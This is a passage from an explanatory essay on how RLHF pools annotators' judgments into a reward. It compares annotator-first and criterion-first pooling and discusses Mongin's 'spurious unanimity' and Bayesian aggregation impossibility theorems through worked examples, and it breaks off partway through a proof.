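# When annotator agreement on individual criteria fails to justify an aggregate reward

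## How annotator judgments are pooled into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of teaching a language model which responses people want. After its initial training, a model can only continue text in the manner of its training texts, including false and harmful ones. Developers therefore ask annotators to judge sample responses. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgments to score any response. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well.

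Pooling combines several annotators' judgments of a response into one score. It matters most where annotators disagree, which is often. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets in which several annotators had judged the same pairs of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Those figures leave out pairs on which nobody saw more than a slight difference.

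Groups of voters and panels of judges also have to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Social choice theorists have studied this problem mathematically since the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem of the 1950s.

### From judgments to training

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps:

1. Annotators rank several outputs of a language model by some standard, such as how harmful they are.
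2. If more than one annotator ranked the same outputs, the developers pool the rankings, for example by majority vote.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the result, so that it can score any output, including outputs that no annotator has seen.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The steps are the same whether the annotator is a person or a language model. In the third step, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the difference between two responses' rewards to the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other.

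The fourth step weighs two things against each other. The language model should earn a high average reward, but it should not drift too far from the model it was before. A number β sets how much the reward counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal outcome of this trade-off as a formula. The trained model produces response y with a probability proportional to

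π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability of y before this training and r(y) is its reward. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start, and let one have a reward one point higher. With β = 1 the trained model produces it about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 5 the ratio is about 148. A small mistake in pooling can therefore become a large change in behaviour, and a great deal hangs on which of two responses gets the higher reward.

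### The table behind the labels

An overall label records which of two responses an annotator prefers, all things considered. An annotator can also compare the responses in a single respect, called a criterion, and that judgment is a per-criterion label. The per-criterion labels for a pair of responses form a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each criterion.

Some datasets record each annotator's judgments on individual criteria as well as an overall preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one in which two crowdworkers and two domain experts independently judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and "overall" preference. Its experiments used only the overall judgments. Many other datasets collect only overall preferences.

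In an invented example, a user asks how much of a common painkiller to take for back pain. Response A states a dose and a daily maximum, then explains at length how the drug works. Response B is short, gives no figures, and tells the user to read the packet and ask a pharmacist. Three annotators each choose the better response on accuracy, safety and relevance. Each then prefers overall the response they chose on more criteria.

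| | Accuracy | Safety | Relevance | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | A | B | A |
| Annotator 2 | A | B | A | A |
| Annotator 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority of the column | A | B | B | A |

All three rows make sense. Annotator 1 thinks a stated maximum protects people better than a general warning, and finds the pharmacology irrelevant. Annotator 2 trusts the pharmacist more on safety but notes that the user asked for a number. Annotator 3 thinks a single figure misleads the many people it does not fit, and that the user needs the short referral.

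### Two orders of pooling

A reward model needs one result from this table, and there are two ways to get it.

In annotator-first pooling, each annotator reaches an overall judgment, and the developers then pool those judgments. The overall labels are A, A and B, so A wins by two to one.

In criterion-first pooling, the developers first pool the annotators' verdicts on each criterion, then apply a combination rule, a formula that turns the verdicts on the criteria into one overall verdict. The majority prefers A on accuracy and B on safety and relevance. Under the rule the annotators used, the response that wins on more criteria is better, so B wins.

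The same nine judgments and the same combination rule gave opposite results only because the order of the two steps changed. Courts with several judges can run into a similar mismatch, called the "doctrinal paradox". *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) recounts that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager pointed it out around 1990. Judgment aggregation, the branch of social choice theory that deals with logically connected judgments, has names for the two orders, which *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) defines. Criterion-first pooling corresponds to a premise-based procedure, which takes a majority vote on each premise and infers the conclusion. Annotator-first pooling corresponds to a conclusion-based procedure, which asks people for the conclusion directly.

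Developers of reward models use both. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, went by criterion. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model learned to predict five separate numbers. To get a single reward, the team computed

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

A response that scores 3, 4 and 4 on these criteria earns 6.95, and one that scores 4, 3 and 4 earns 6.8, so a point of correctness counts for more than a point of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues, rather than the annotators, chose the weights, picking those that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. However, this is not a pure case of combining separate criteria, because helpfulness is itself close to an overall judgment. Zhang and colleagues take the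 annotators' preferences between responses directly from the helpfulness scores.

Reward models differ in how they combine scores. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) scores five dimensions and takes their unweighted average. An earlier model, ArmoRM, scores 19 attributes and combines them using learned weights that vary with the prompt.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset from the same company, NVIDIA, pools verdicts across annotators. Three to five annotators per pair each gave one verdict, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three verdicts that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. Verdicts of 1, 1, 2 and −3 would become a 1, "slightly better" for the second response, and the label would not reflect the strong dissent. If even the three closest verdicts lay more than two points apart,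 the team dropped the pair, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Each annotator also wrote a sentence or two to justify the verdict, but the pooled label depends only on the numbers.

Both orders also appear in proposals for reform. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that a jury of annotators could rank the responses to each prompt, and that an explicit voting rule could merge the rankings before anyone fits a reward model. They also sketch a design in which ethical principles replace the voters. The system would learn to rate responses on each principle separately, and then learn how to merge those ratings.

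### The Pareto principle

Whatever the order, it seems hard to reject the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should rank it higher. For a reward model, this means that if every annotator prefers response A to response B, A should get the higher reward. The principle is one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, and Halpern and colleagues define it for reward learning as "unanimity".

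The principle is a weak requirement. It applies only where annotators agree on the ranking, so it never requires weighing one annotator against another or measuring how strongly they feel. Even a dictatorial rule, which always copies one fixed annotator, satisfies it, because that annotator shares any preference that everyone holds. Halpern and colleagues do not expect unanimity to be common in practice. They study the principle because a method that violates it ignores "the strongest possible consensus signal" and fails a requirement that every standard voting rule meets.

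Whether the principle applies depends only on the table's column of overall labels, not on the annotators' reasons in the cells to the left.

### Two questions about agreement

Agreement can appear in the overall column or in the columns for the criteria, and each place raises a question of its own.

It is unclear whether a unanimous overall preference justifies a higher reward when the annotators' reasons conflict. Suppose all three annotators had preferred response A. The Pareto principle then requires giving A the higher reward. But one annotator might consider A more accurate and less safe, while another considers it safer and less accurate, so each rejects part of the other's case for A. Their agreement may deserve less weight than agreement based on shared reasons.

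The other question is whether agreement on each criterion justifies the reward that a combination rule computes from the criteria. Developers who use such a rule may never ask annotators for an overall label. In the painkiller example, every criterion had a two-to-one majority, and the rule combined those majorities into a win for B, which two of the three annotators thought was the worse response. The remaining question is how much agreement on the criteria would rule this out, and for which combination rules.

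Answering one question does not settle the other, since a method can respect every unanimous overall label and still handle the criteria badly, or the reverse. The question about criteria matters in practice because splitting up the judgment is often recommended. Coyne, who argues that annotators play different roles for different qualities of a response, advises developers to "decompose annotation into separable dimensions" and to build a separate process for each. Coyne does not resolve how much each dimension should then count.

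### Disagreement as noise, and disagreement without error

Ordinary reward modelling rarely addresses these questions because it starts from an assumption that settles them. Conitzer and colleagues write that RLHF methods assume a "ground-truth reward function" that human preferences reflect, apart from noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) states the part of this assumption that concerns pooling: "when annotators disagree, aggregation recovers the true signal". If annotators perceive one shared standard with some error, then agreement is a sign that they perceived it correctly, and pooling cancels much of the error where they did not.

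The same assumption underlies panels of language models. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, study panels in which each model scores a response on several attributes, and they assume that each attribute has one correct score. If the judges' errors are independent and centre on that score, the average of nine equally good judges has a typical error one third as large as a single judge's. But real errors can also be lopsided. For instance, when a judge returns garbled output, the software may record zeros for every attribute. Acharya and colleagues therefore replace the average with the geometric median, the list of scores with the smallest total distance from all the judges' lists. This protects the result against a minority of broken judges, but it still estimates a single correct answer and does not account for judges who work properly and disagree.

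When cleaning the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues removed about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. They acknowledged that such differences can come from individual preference as well as misunderstanding. All stages of filtering together removed about half of the annotations.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of divisive pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or a prompt that left the task unclear. For example, when the question was whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, annotators had to choose between a response of 356 words and one of 53. Outright errors in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed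 only moderately when they sorted the same cases independently, but they still suggest that dissent isn't mostly carelessness. Reward models' scores favoured one response about as decisively on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

Real data surely contain both mistakes and honest differences. Social choice theorems leave out the mistakes and assume people who disagree but are each coherent, meaning that their rankings contain no cycles and their conclusions follow from their own premises. Halpern and colleagues note that pooling can go wrong even then. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle although no individual's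 do, and no set of scores can reproduce them. Averaging can't remove the cycle by canceling errors, because these rankings contain none. With three thousand annotators in the same proportions, each majority would still be two thirds and the cycle would remain.

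## Unanimous preferences that rest on conflicting reasons

When all annotators rank two responses the same way, the Pareto principle requires developers to follow that ranking. Philippe Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this is sometimes a mistake, because people can agree on a ranking for reasons that contradict each other. In his view, this "spurious unanimity" gives nobody else a reason to adopt the ranking.

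### The argument from reasons

Mongin thinks that the Pareto principle owes much of its appeal to two other principles that resemble it. One is the democratic principle that the state should carry out whatever all citizens decide on. But people may vote unanimously for a candidate for tactical reasons even though some prefer a rival, so a unanimous vote need not reflect a unanimous preference. The other is the welfare principle that society should take any option that makes everyone better off. But people may prefer what is worse for them, as when a smoker prefers to keep smoking. Without support from these two principles, the Pareto principle is only a claim about what an outside observer, such as a policymaker, should conclude from shared preferences.

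Overall labels fit this bare version best. Annotators do not vote on how a model should behave, and they are usually not the users whose welfare is at stake.

Mongin's argument against the bare version has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
2. The mere fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The observer may draw on nothing except people's preferences and their reasons for them.

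Mongin uses tastes to argue that bare preferences are not reasons. If I prefer reading to exercise, it does not follow that I should read instead of exercising, or that libraries should get more public money, even if everybody shares my taste. The restriction on what the observer may draw on comes from the Pareto principle itself, which is individualistic and does not let the observer add values of their own. Defenders of the usual principle restrict the observer even further, to preferences alone, so they have to treat bare preferences as reasons.

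If all three premises hold, the observer's reasons can come only from the individuals' reasons. The observer can adopt those reasons where they agree, but needs a further principle to decide between them where they conflict, and the individualistic restriction rules that out. In that case, the individuals' agreement on a ranking doesn't compel the observer to accept it, but doesn't support the opposite ranking either. Mongin writes that the observer's deliberation "has no determinate outcome".

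The problem comes from how the reasons are distributed among people, not from anyone being careless or irrational. Mongin assumes reflective people who can each coherently defend their preference.

Mongin sometimes describes spurious unanimity as agreement between people who merely differ in their reasons, but the argument has force only when accepting one person's reasons means rejecting another's. If one annotator prefers a response because it is accurate, another prefers it because it is polite, and neither disputes the other's point, the observer has two reasons for the response and none against it. The argument also has no force for someone who thinks a shared preference deserves respect whatever the reasons for it, and later defences of unanimity start from that view.

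### The bridge

Mongin's main example concerns two neighbouring countries, L and T. L is poor and peaceful, with old crafts and simple farming that does little harm to the environment. T has grown rich quickly, and this has harmed its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them if the people of L agree, and they all do.

One group in L supports the bridge because it expects an influx of goods, people and techniques from T to end a way of life it considers backward. The other group supports it because it expects T's businesses to take no interest in so small a country, so the bridge will bring a little convenience without disrupting the traditional way of life it treasures. This second group would presumably turn against the bridge if it came to share the first group's forecast. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not use this agreement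 to justify funding the bridge.

The formal version uses expected utility, which multiplies the value of each possible consequence by its probability and adds up the results. Let E be an event that may or may not happen, and let c and c′ be two consequences. Option a leads to c if E happens and to c′ if it does not. Option b does the reverse. For any person with probabilities P and utilities U, the expected utility of a minus that of b is

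[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)].

Person 1 thinks E is more likely than not and prefers c to c′, so both brackets are positive. Person 2 thinks E is less likely than not and prefers c′ to c, so both brackets are negative. The product is positive for both people, so both prefer a, although they disagree about whether E is likely and which of c and c′ is better.

Mongin shows that in Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, spurious unanimity arises whenever two people rank some pair of consequences in opposite ways and their probabilities differ, however slightly. For example, one person might put the chance of rain at 32% and another at 30%, while both agree that a spinner, independent of the weather, has a 27.5% chance of landing on red. The event that it rains, or that it stays dry and the spinner lands on red, then has a probability of 50.7% for the first person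 and 49.25% for the second, which puts them on opposite sides of one half. If they also rank two consequences in opposite ways, someone can build a pair of options on which they agree for opposite reasons.

This result doesn't show that spurious unanimity is common among annotators. Savage's theory covers every conceivable option, including ones constructed so that disagreements cancel out, while an annotator sees only a few responses.

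### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a simpler example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel that only one will survive. The first assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing. The second assigns the same utilities to his own victory and defeat, so he ranks the outcomes in the opposite order. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win.

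If each man believes he has exactly an 85% chance of winning, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 to him, more than the 0 he gets from staying at home. Both prefer to fight, so the Pareto principle requires society to rank the duel above no duel.

Averaging the two men's beliefs and values separately gives a different answer. Their average belief gives each man an even chance of winning. Their average utility is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, so the duel is worth −2, compared with 0 for no duel. The men also agree only because their beliefs contradict each other. Each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning exceeds five sixths, and no single forecast can give both men such a chance.

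Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that it should forbid the duel. This caution is right, because averaging probabilities and utilities separately sometimes supports a spuriously unanimous choice. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe two people who choose between a risky prospect and an alternative worth 0 to both. One person thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.6 and would gain 20 in it, but lose 10 in state 2. The other thinks state 2 has a probability of 0.6 and would gain 20 in it, but lose 10 in state 1. Each values the risky prospect at 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Their reasons conflict as the duellists' do, but the prospect's average utility is 5 in both states, which is still better than 0.

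The same pattern can occur when people choose rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds majority rule because each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side, though at least one camp must be wrong.

Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, report that the objection from spurious unanimity has become "fairly well accepted". They also point out that the duel is a private arrangement that the law may or may not permit, while the bridge is a public good. A reward model is more like the bridge, since its scores shape responses for many people who never saw the labels.

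### Two annotators and one response

Applying these examples about citizens and duellists to annotators is an extrapolation. The nearest precedent is a 1968 example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which a decision maker consults experts about both the likelihood and the desirability of outcomes. Metschl notes in *Agents in Discord* that Raiffa's decision maker, unlike a society considering duels, has no opinion apart from the experts'. Developers who fit a reward model only to annotators' labels are in much the same position.

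In Metschl's adaptation of Raiffa's example, Alice and Bob both prefer option y to option x. Alice values y at 5.0 and x at 4.4, while Bob values them at 6.9 and 4.1. If the decision maker averages their probabilities and their utilities separately, y is worth 4.45 and x is worth 6, so the ranking reverses.

The same thing can happen with annotators. Suppose a user describes a long quarrel with a sibling and asks what to do. Response A advises writing a frank letter. Response B suggests waiting a week before deciding anything. Suppose also that the letter would either end all contact between the two (outcome c) or reconcile them. Annotator 1 thinks it will probably end contact and the user would be better off without the sibling. Annotator 2 thinks it will probably reconcile them and this would be good. Both consider B mildly useful.

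| | Probability of c | Value of c | Value of reconciliation | Expected value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Averaged beliefs and values | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both overall labels favour A, so annotator-first pooling ranks A higher, whether the developers count votes or average the expected values. If they instead average the beliefs and the values separately and then combine the averages, A is worth 0 and B ranks higher.

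The averaged belief doesn't affect this result. Whether contact ends or the siblings reconcile, one annotator gets the outcome they wanted and the other gets the one they feared. The average value is 0 in both cases, so A would be worth 0 under any forecast. B is worth 0.3 to each annotator either way.

This does not prove, however, that B is the better response. Averaging is itself a principle for settling conflicts, and Mongin's premises do not supply one. It also assumes that a value of +1 means the same for both annotators. And if B were worth −0.1 to each of them, averaging would favour A. The example shows only that unanimous labels and separately pooled beliefs and values can favour different responses. Impossibility theorems show that this conflict extends well beyond simple averages.

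The example also assumes that an annotator's label combines a forecast with a judgment of how good the forecast outcome would be. *RLHS* (2025) models feedback this way, with evaluators judging an interaction by the utility they expect based on their own predictions of what will follow. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs affect preference labels. One group of participants first watched a self-driving car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. All participants then compared a video of the car driving faster with one of it driving more cautiously.

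Participants who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and the control group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers in which participants were extremely confident. The study supports the assumption that labels depend partly on beliefs, but it concerned beliefs about a car's abilities and did not test whether unanimous labels rested on conflicting reasons.

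### Agreement without uncertainty

Some economists accept the objection when people assign different probabilities, but keep the Pareto principle when everyone agrees on the probabilities or knows the outcome. Mongin thinks the objection also applies in those cases, and changes the bridge example to remove the uncertainty.

Everyone in L now knows that the bridge will have exactly two consequences: the traditional way of life will disappear, and the poor will live more conveniently. The "cynics" welcome the end of tradition but dislike the gain for the poor, who they fear will demand more say in politics once they are better off. The "sentimentalists" welcome the gain for the poor and regret the loss of tradition. Each group cares more about the consequence it welcomes than about the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Invented numbers show the pattern:

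| | Tradition disappears | The poor gain convenience | Bridge overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Sentimentalists | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Mongin argues that the observer has to decide whether each consequence is good or bad, and that the Pareto principle doesn't help with this. An observer who supports the bridge must, according to Mongin, have sided with either the cynics or the sentimentalists.

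That last step does not seem to follow. An observer could agree with the cynics that the end of tradition is welcome and with the sentimentalists that the poor should gain, and so support the bridge for two reasons that neither group holds together. But the observer could equally share each group's dislikes and oppose the bridge. Both positions use only the individuals' own reasons, which supports Mongin's broader claim that conflicting reasons leave the matter open.

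Still, the case against following the agreement is weaker here than in the duel. Nobody is mistaken about what will happen, and everyone gets a result they consider good on balance. Averaging the values doesn't overturn the agreement either, since the averages are +1 for each consequence and +2 overall. In the duel, contradictory forecasts let both men expect to gain from an outcome that was bad for them on average. There are no such forecasts here, so the objection rests entirely on Mongin's argument about reasons.

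Metschl cites a similar political example from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which a Catholic and a communist both prefer a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion to no plan at all. Presumably the Catholic values the prohibition and the communist values the insurance.

This version comes closest to judging responses by criteria. Suppose two annotators compare comments on a user's short story. Response A is blunt and goes through the story line by line, while response B is kind and brief. Annotator 1 thinks bluntness helps writers but so much detail overwhelms them. Annotator 2 likes the detail but finds the tone hurtful. They agree about what the two responses are like, and both prefer A, but their labels for tone and level of detail would conflict.

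Mongin compares such cases to the economist Kelvin Lancaster's theory that consumers want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. Neither the cynics nor the sentimentalists care about the bridge itself. Mongin suspects that economists overlook spurious unanimity in such cases because they are used to breaking a preference into parts only under uncertainty. Developers who train only on overall labels also don't break preferences into parts.

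### How finely to describe a reason

Whether two people share a reason depends on how specifically one describes it. Both duellists could say that they want to fight because they expect to win, and under that description their reasons match. But with enough detail, hardly any two people have the same reason for anything, and almost all unanimity would look spurious.

Mongin concedes that a different account of people's reasons might turn a spurious agreement into a genuine one, but replies that a theory of rational choice has to set the standard. In expected utility theory, only the probabilities of events and the utilities of consequences can justify a preference between options. These make precise the everyday distinction between beliefs and desires. Mongin suspects that spurious unanimity would arise under other theories too, provided that they treat beliefs and desires as independent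 reasons and cover enough options, but does not try to prove it.

The standard applies only if people actually reason with the probabilities and utilities attributed to them. Savage's theory derives both from a person's choices, so they may describe a preference without explaining it. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) explicitly requires that the beliefs and utilities representing a preference also be the person's rationale for it. Likewise, a statistical model can split annotators' labels into beliefs and values without revealing their reasons.

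Written explanations give more direct evidence of annotators' reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. They sorted the explanations into eight categories, such as factual knowledge or the absence of a mention. When all four annotators chose the same label, two explanations fell into the same category 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in another, though the lower figure comes from only about 25 items. These rates also depend on the level of description, and a finer set of categories would probably have produced fewer matches.

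Even one annotator can reach the same label for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same people judge a statement against a text and then against an image. It compared 850 pairs of their explanations, all for items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between the two versions. In 234 pairs the annotator kept the label and gave a similar rationale, and in 157 they kept the label but changed the rationale. Both studies show that identical labels often rest on different reasons, but neither shows how often those reasons conflict, and neither concerns preferences between responses.

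Mongin's reply is incomplete because expected utility theory requires the observer to look at probabilities and utilities but doesn't specify which outcomes to attach them to. In the sibling example, suppose that each annotator ultimately cares only about the user's happiness. Annotator 1 is certain that the user will be happier if contact ends and unhappier otherwise, and Annotator 2 is certain of the reverse. If the outcomes are defined as "happier" and "unhappier", both annotators give "happier" a probability of 0.9 and value it at +1 and the alternative at −1. Their beliefs and values then agree completely. Averaging them gives response A a score of 0.8, and A beats B.

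The philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse made a related point, which Mongin and Pivato explain in their handbook chapter. An outcome that counts as a final consequence under one description is an uncertain prospect under a more thorough one, so an observer who keeps refining the description may keep switching between two options. Mongin had already called this kind of criticism powerful when others made it against economists who apply the Pareto principle only to final consequences, but he did not consider what it meant for the diagnosis of spurious unanimity.

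For reward models, the level of description depends on what developers ask. The two annotators agree on whether a response is good for the user, but disagree on whether it will bring the siblings together and on whether that would be good. Their disagreement matters even if developers ask only the broader question. If either annotator accepted the other's forecast about the letter but kept their own view of the sibling, they would value A at −0.8 instead of 0.8 and would prefer B.

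## Theorems on pooling beliefs and values separately

In the sibling example, averaging two annotators' forecasts and values separately reversed a ranking they both agreed on. Several theorems show that hardly any method of pooling forecasts and values separately avoids this problem, even if methods can give the annotators unequal weights. These theorems build on an older result about groups in which everyone assigns the same probabilities.

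### When everyone shares the same probabilities

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, studied choices between lotteries, which are options that give each possible outcome a known probability. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, with some utility function of its own.
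3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function u₀ is a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, plus a constant:

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The third assumption is a version of the Pareto principle that covers only ties, so it allows negative weights. If the group must also follow every unanimous weak preference, no weight can be negative.

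The proof starts with two lotteries that give each individual the same expected utility. The group must value them equally, so its valuation depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, the toss is worth the average of their values, both to each individual and to the group. Other odds give the corresponding weighted average. Only a weighted sum plus a constant always preserves these averages, so the group's valuation must have that form.

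The weights do not directly measure anyone's importance, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If someone multiplies their utilities by ten, dividing their weight by ten leaves the group's ranking unchanged. Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism, but Mongin and Pivato describe the debate over that reading as unsettled.

Harsanyi's assumption that the probabilities are known is a strong one. Gilboa and colleagues point out that individuals face the same lotteries only if they agree on the odds, so Harsanyi's individuals can differ in their values but not their beliefs. Real disagreements are often about beliefs. For example, people may all want peace and prosperity but expect different policies to bring them.

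### One genuine and one spurious agreement

In Bayesian decision theory, a person forms probabilities and utilities independently of each other and then maximises expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked whether a group could do the same. They looked for a general procedure that meets these conditions:

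- The group's probabilities depend only on the individuals' probabilities.
- The group's utilities depend only on the individuals' utilities.
- Where the individuals' beliefs are unanimous, the group adopts them.
- The group maximises expected utility, and its choices always respect the Pareto principle.

They proved that such a procedure must pool beliefs dictatorially, meaning that the group's probabilities always equal those of one fixed individual. This rules out any averaging that gives weight to more than one person.

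The sibling example shows the source of the conflict. Annotator 1 expected the frank letter to end contact (outcome c) and welcomed that, while Annotator 2 expected it to lead to reconciliation (outcome r) and wanted that. Both annotators valued response A, which recommended the letter, at 0.8 and response B at 0.3.

A third option could use a fair coin toss to choose between c and r. Both annotators would value it at 0, halfway between their values of +1 and −1, so both would prefer B to the coin toss. This agreement is genuine because everyone accepts the odds of a fair coin, whereas their shared preference for A over B is spurious.

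Suppose the group gives c a probability of q if the user sends the letter, and has utilities g(c), g(r) and g(B). If the Pareto principle covers both agreements, then

q·g(c) + (1 − q)·g(r) > g(B) > ½·g(c) + ½·g(r).

Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives

(q − ½) × [g(c) − g(r)] > 0.

The group must therefore either expect c and prefer it, like Annotator 1, or expect r and prefer it, like Annotator 2. It cannot stay neutral or take its forecast from one annotator and its values from the other.

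This conclusion requires both agreements. If the principle covers only the genuine one, the group can average everything and rank B above A. If it covers only the spurious one, the group can set q at one half and value both c and r above B, which neither annotator does.

Giving one annotator slightly more weight is not enough either. Suppose Annotator 1 has a weight of w in both averages and Annotator 2 has a weight of 1 − w. Response A is then worth 0.8 × (2w − 1)² to the group, so it stays above B only if one annotator has a weight of more than about 0.81. If B were worth 0.79 to each annotator instead of 0.3, that weight would have to exceed 0.996. The principle applies however small A's lead is, so satisfying it in every case requires giving one annotator all the weight.

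A general argument for two people uses Harsanyi's weighted sum. If the Pareto principle covers all options, including those with disputed probabilities, the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the two individuals' expected utilities. Set the utility scales so that some fixed outcome is worth 0 to everyone, and consider options that differ only in one state of the world, s. For those options,

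p₀(s)·u₀ = a₁·p₁(s)·u₁ + a₂·p₂(s)·u₂.

The group's utility function u₀ has to be the same in every state. If the two people's values differ by more than a choice of scale, the ratio of a₁·p₁(s) to a₂·p₂(s) must therefore be constant across states. If both weights are nonzero, p₁ must be proportional to p₂, and since each adds up to 1, they are equal. So if the two people's beliefs differ, one of the weights is zero.

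### Theorems about particular people

Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem concerns a procedure that must work for many possible groups, so it leaves open whether a compromise exists for particular people. *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2012, first published in 1989) examines whether the beliefs and values of given individuals can be merged into those of a single Bayesian agent. For two people who differ in both beliefs and values, the only Bayesian agent that respects all their shared strict preferences is a copy of one of them.

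*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) extended this kind of result to larger groups in Savage's theory. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* later restated it in a simpler framework and separated the roles of beliefs and values. If nobody's probabilities are a linear combination of the others', the group must copy one person's utilities. If the utilities are independent in a similar sense, the group must copy one person's probabilities. When both conditions hold, the group must copy both from the same person.

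The possible group rankings depend on the version of the Pareto principle. If it only requires the group to be indifferent between two options when everyone is, the group may instead reverse one person's ranking, because reversing a ranking preserves its ties. A stronger version requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Even dictatorship fails this version, because the dictator may be indifferent where someone else has a preference, so no solution remains.

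The independence conditions limit how far these theorems apply to annotation. A hundred people's probabilities can be linearly independent only if there are at least a hundred possible states. If developers ask a hundred annotators about five possible effects of a response, this version of the theorem doesn't apply, and Mongin notes that compromises may exist. The two-person result requires only that the two people have different beliefs and sufficiently different values.

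One way to avoid the impossibility is to let the utility of an outcome vary with the state of the world, as the value of money might depend on whether its owner is alive. The group can then add up the individuals' expected utilities, which satisfies every version of the Pareto principle. But its beliefs can no longer be inferred from its preferences, because many combinations of probabilities and utilities would produce the same preferences. Mongin thinks this avoids the paradox only by giving up Bayesianism. When further assumptions make the group's probabilities determinate again, similar impossibility results return for parts of the state space. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, likewise found that compromises between two people remain very restricted in such a setting.

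Developers can take this option because a reward model doesn't need its own beliefs. If they add up the annotators' expected values, A scores 1.6 and B scores 0.6, which preserves the unanimous ranking. The theorems are a problem only for developers who want the reward to follow from one pooled forecast and one pooled set of values.

### Limiting the Pareto principle to agreed probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues want the group to have beliefs and values of its own, so they weaken the Pareto principle instead. They call an option a lottery only if all individuals agree on the probability of every outcome it could produce. Their restricted Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries if every individual is. The coin toss between c and r is a lottery, but response A is not.

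They prove that the condition holds exactly when the group pools both beliefs and values linearly:

p₀ = v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ and u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ.

The belief weights v add up to 1 and can differ from the value weights w. Both kinds can be negative unless further conditions rule this out.

It may seem surprising that a condition about undisputed probabilities determines how to pool disputed ones. The proof works by combining disputed events into events on which everyone agrees:

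1. If every individual gives an event E a probability of one half, the group must do so too. Suppose the group considered E more likely than that, and preferred some outcome x to another outcome y. Compare an option that leads to x if E happens and to y otherwise with an option that does the reverse. Every individual sees two even chances and is indifferent, but the group would prefer the option that leads to x if E happens. This violates the condition.
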